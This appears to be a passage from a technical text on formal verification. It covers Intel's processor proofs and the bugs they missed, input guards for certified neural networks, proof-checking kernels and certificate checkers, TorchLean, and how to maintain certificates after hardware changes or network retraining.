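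Intel dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the Core i7's execution cluster. Engineers still ran simple tests early on and a moderate number of harder ones, and they used testing as a temporary backup where proofs were late. The cluster has more than 2,700 microinstructions, and symbolic simulation could check most of them directly. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at a time, for a total of about twenty person-years. That staffing was similar to an ordinary testing team's for a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger. A new processor typically takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proofs were roughly 2% of the work or less.

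Much of the team's effort went into writing specifications. For the processor's public instructions, the team could start from Intel's manuals, which describe them in two volumes. The microinstructions used only by the processor's internal programs were usually the hardest to specify, because they often lacked precise documentation.

The design changed throughout the project, so the team ran a representative selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week. The nightly runs caught most of the errors, and the weekly runs caught the rest. These runs took a fraction of the computing time of a typical set of simulations.

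### Assumptions and don't-care cases

For each microinstruction op, and each port where it can start, the team proved a statement of this form:

B and E and I ⇒ result = spec(op, operands).

B contains the basic conditions for running the operation at that port. E contains assumptions about the rest of the processor, and I contains assumptions about the cluster's internal state. If any of them is false, the theorem allows any result, so contradictory assumptions would make the theorem true even of a broken circuit.

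Engineers often discovered the assumptions a proof needed while attempting it. When the proof failed, they looked for a missing condition and added it, repeating this until the proof succeeded or they found an error in the design. An added condition might, however, exclude a failure that can really happen.

To guard against this, the team proved the internal assumptions from an invariant. They also had a program turn every assumption into a checker that ran alongside simulations of the whole chip and reported any violation. Kaivola and colleagues call this "extremely useful", and it led them to correct many assumptions. The checkers could only catch violations that occurred in a simulation. Sketchpad's controlling program makes a similar check during every real calculation by confirming that each view is in the table.

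A specification can also leave part of a result open. If a manual leaves a status bit undefined after a certain instruction, the specification can treat the bit as a don't-care, and the proof accepts either value. Deciding which cases were really don't-cares was the largest systematic problem in specifying the microinstructions. Sometimes the manual left a detail undefined, but compatibility with earlier processors required one particular behaviour.

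### The five missed bugs

Kaivola and colleagues list five bugs that the proofs missed:

| Bug | Where it appeared | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point store signaled an event incorrectly when it received negative infinity from another unit | Manufactured samples | The specification treated the event as a don't-care |
| When two threads set a mode bit at the same moment, one value ended up in both | Manufactured samples | Nobody had verified this logic yet |
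| Certain loads produced the wrong type of fault | Manufactured samples | The cluster followed its protocol, but the protocol was wrong |
| The processor reported a loss of precision for some very small results that were exact | Simulation of the whole chip | The specification came from an earlier project and lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Simulation of the whole chip | Nobody had verified this logic yet |

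Three of the bugs therefore came from wrong specifications, two from unfinished work, and none from an invalid proof. Fewer bugs reached silicon from this cluster than from any other, but the clusters do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs.

The circuit and its specification contained the same precision bug, so a proof that they matched could not reveal it. Kaivola and Kohatsu had warned of this after their work on the Pentium 4 divider. Written specifications were often incomplete or out of date, so verifiers had to work out some of the intended behaviour from the circuit and could copy its mistakes into the specification.

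A second, independent description helps catch mistakes in a specification. Intel's testers already had a reference model of the microinstructions, and Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing the formal specifications with it would probably have exposed at least two of the three mistakes.

### Specifications and input guards for networks

Algorithmic tasks avoid much of this trouble. We know what 57 + 68 should be without studying a network, and a new network doesn't have to reproduce an older one's quirks.

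A specification can still be wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a wrong one, such as an outdated tax schedule, is "certified just as readily" as a right one. Their tax network follows the American schedule for 2024, so its error bound doesn't apply to later years. Enumeration exposed the wrong constant in their calendar network because the reference calendar was right. If someone had built the reference from the same wrong constant, the network would have matched it on every date and the certificate would have passed.

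Users can also give a network inputs outside its certified domain. A network will usually still produce an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that the guarantee doesn't apply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore list a guard for each certified network, which is a cheap check that the calling program should make:

| Network | Unsuitable input | What the network returns | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
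| Day of the week | A date that doesn't exist, such as 30 February | Some weekday | Validate the date |
| Sudoku | A grid with empty cells | "Invalid" | Count the filled cells |
| King in check | An impossible position, such as one with two white kings | Possibly a false check | Check the pieces and kings |
| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | An atom with too many bonds | No hydrogen atoms | Compare the bonds with the atom's limit |
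| Genes in DNA | An unknown letter | "Not in a gene" | Check the letters |
| Income tax | An income above $2 million | An increasingly inaccurate amount | Flag the income |

Some networks need only a check of the input's format. For example, every correctly encoded 16-digit string is in the domain of the Luhn network. For the shortest-path and maze networks, the guard instead flags any output at the network's upper limit. An extra ReLU neuron could do this test inside the network.

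Most of what people ask language models to do, such as summarizing a letter, has no exact specification. Even Sketchpad's translation of word problems into calculations has none, because writing one would require defining what every possible English description means.

### Which programs a proof depends on

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof also relies on the program that checked it. HOL Light, the prover Harrison used for Intel's division algorithms, keeps the critical part of this program small. It represents theorems as a protected data type, and only a few functions, which implement basic rules of logic, can create them. Users can write programs that find proofs automatically, but those programs have to build each theorem by calling the basic functions. A bug in such a program may stop it from finding a proof but can't produce a false theorem. The small trusted core is called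 a kernel, and Lean also has one.

The automatic procedures in ACL2, the prover used for the AMD and Centaur proofs, don't reduce each proof to basic steps for a small kernel to check, so users have to trust much more code.

Intel's Forte system combines the two approaches. According to Kaivola and Kohatsu, its theorem prover follows the same design as HOL Light but also accepts as a theorem any suitable statement about bits that the system calculates to be true. Users can therefore use the results of circuit checks directly in a proof, but they must also trust the code for BDDs and symbolic simulation.

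Machine checking has advantages even when it requires trusting a larger program. While proving facts about their rounding specifications, Kaivola and Kohatsu found a gap that close readers had long missed. They doubt that human reviewers would read most circuit proofs carefully enough, because the proofs are mathematically dull.

Errors can also arise when a network is translated between programs. Developers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to an exchange format called ONNX, and load that file into a verifier. George and colleagues explain that some exporters record only the operations from one run, so they can miss a branch that the run didn't take. Programs may also pad the edges of an image differently. The verifier may then prove a property of a network that differs slightly from the one in use.

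### Verifiers that produce checkable proofs

Neural network verifiers are large programs, and most of those in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying such a program directly as "close to infeasible". Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each result for a separate program to check. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this is useful only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees.

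To show that no counterexample exists, the verifier Marabou can produce a tree of cases, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes. The small network from the section on splitting cases shows how this works. It computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. To prove that y never exceeds 2, one multiplies the limits on the inputs by suitable numbers and adds them up:

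| Case | Limits and multipliers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron inactive | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2, so h₂ ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 |
| Both neurons active | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |
| First active, second inactive | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |

The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find the right cases and multipliers, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. The checker also confirms that each split covers both states of a neuron. It accepts a step that passes through a ReLU, such as the one from x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 to h₂ ≤ 2, only if the step matches an entry in a fixed list of permitted steps.

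In general, suppose the conditions are Ax ≤ b, and the verifier must prove gx ≤ β using a list of multipliers λ. If no multiplier is negative, then λAx ≤ λb. The checker therefore only needs to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that λA = g, and that λb ≤ β. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier designed to accept a certificate only after it passes a check like this, done in exact fractions.

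Exact fractions matter because rounding errors can affect the checker too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker can still expose many of the verifier's mistakes. If rounding has led Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the check should fail at one of the final cases and warn the user. Sometimes the conclusion is right and only the written proof is faulty. Another solver may then be able to prove the case that failed.

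Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker, Imarabou, in Imandra, a system that can run a program and prove theorems about it. Imarabou uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if a set of multipliers passes the check, the corresponding linear conditions have no solution. They also proved some facts about how the checker handles case splits, but left a proof of the whole checker to future work. Imarabou is more reliable than the original checker but scales somewhat less well.

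Elboher and colleagues report that storing such proofs greatly increases a verifier's memory use, and that verifiers have to turn off some optimizations while producing them. They propose merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose possible outputs include every output of the original. One proof would show that the smaller network covers the original, and another that the smaller network has the desired property. In 2025 they had not tested whether this saves as much as they expect.

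### TorchLean

TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the theorem prover Lean, is meant to ensure that a proof describes the same network that runs. A developer defines a network once, and TorchLean uses that definition for training, running and verification. Lean also rejects some common programming errors, such as combining lists of numbers whose sizes don't match.

TorchLean can calculate its own bounds or check bounds from an outside program. George and colleagues tried both on 30 robustness problems for a network that reads handwritten digits:

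| Method | Problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds in Lean | 0 | 6 seconds |
| Optimized linear bounds in Lean | 6 | 14 seconds |
| Outside program, before any check in Lean | 13 | 8 seconds |

The last result becomes a TorchLean guarantee only if Lean also checks the bounds, so for now the checked methods solve fewer than half as many problems. Another test used a digit classifier with only 650 parameters. It labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker proved that 318 would keep the correct label after any change of up to 0.02 in each input value. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds.

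Even the checked results for the 30 problems depend on the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but can't be verified in Lean's kernel. TorchLean also defines float32 bit by bit, which makes such verification possible but is much slower. One stage of training a small controller took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with this definition, about 80,000 times as long.

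### Keeping hardware proofs up to date

Kaivola and Kohatsu needed proofs that were easy to modify, because the Pentium 4 divider kept changing while they verified it and they expected Intel to use the proofs for at least five years.

Their first complete proof, for one operation, was about 15,000 lines. They thought most of the work was done, but copying the proof for each of the divider's roughly twenty variants would have produced 300,000 lines. They rewrote it so that the variants could share most of the reasoning, which brought the total for all of them to about 45,000 lines. The rewrite took longer than the original proofs.

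One of their techniques was to name any detail that might change. For example, they defined a condition called in_bounds and used that name throughout a proof instead of writing a < 2²³. If the limit changed, they had to repair only the facts that depended directly on the number.

Highly automated proofs often survived small design changes without editing. After a large change, though, proofs made of many simple steps were easier to fix because a person could still follow the argument.

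Kaivola and Kohatsu's division of the circuit into regions also helped. Each automatic check covers one region and doesn't depend on how the gates inside it produce their result. Most design changes are local, so they might require a new description of one region but not a new overall proof. After each round of changes, Kaivola and Kohatsu reran all the proofs overnight.

The Core i7 team's work was easier because they could reuse proof code and tested strategies from earlier processors, and Kaivola and colleagues report that later projects were considerably easier still.

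### When a network's weights change

Retraining a network usually changes many of its weights, whereas a circuit designer may change only one module. As with quantization, a certificate for the old weights no longer applies after retraining, even if the network gives the same answers in tests.

If the certificate is a finite check that takes little compute, the remedy for a changed model is to rerun it. Sketchpad's check takes only minutes and needs no human work. The saved certificate includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's files, so nobody should mistake it for a certificate of another version.

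Mohsenvand also used the check during training. Every 100 steps, the training program tested all 2,446 views and gave the model extra practice on any whose margin was below 2. When he later trained the model to hold conversations, he included arithmetic views in every step. The new version passed the whole check again, and its smallest margin on the laptop rose from 3.02 to 4.56. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model would still have passed after training on conversations alone.

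A proof based on a network's mechanism can sometimes be reused as well. Gross and colleagues could run the same strategies on all 151 of their networks because they had all learned the same method. But Wu and colleagues' program proved nothing for many networks that did not fit its explanation.

If retraining changes the mechanism, someone has to find the new one and write a new proof, and it is hard to predict how long this will take. An engineer whose circuit proof fails can ask the designer what changed, but nobody designed the new weights. A finite check is therefore much easier to maintain for a network likely to change often, if the task allows one.

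Researchers have also tried to reuse parts of earlier verifications. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses methods that use the similarity between two versions of a network, such as before and after fine-tuning. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes verifying a range of weights at once.

Suppose a neuron computes wx, where x lies between 0 and 10, and its output must stay below 22. If w can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, the output is at most 21, so the proof covers every retrained weight in that range. If the range extends to 2.3, the bound rises to 23 and the proof fails, although most weights in the range keep the output below 22. A wider range allows more retraining but makes the property harder to prove.

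Another option is to leave the certified weights alone. Sketchpad's extra weights can be switched off, which makes the model's outputs bit-for-bit identical to the original's. In one arrangement, the original model writes the conversation, and the extra weights are on only while the model writes a calculation for the sheet. But the original model then determines when the sheet is used, and it used the sheet for only 80.9% of the problems that needed it. The retrained version used it for 98.9%, and certifying its new weights required only another run of the check.
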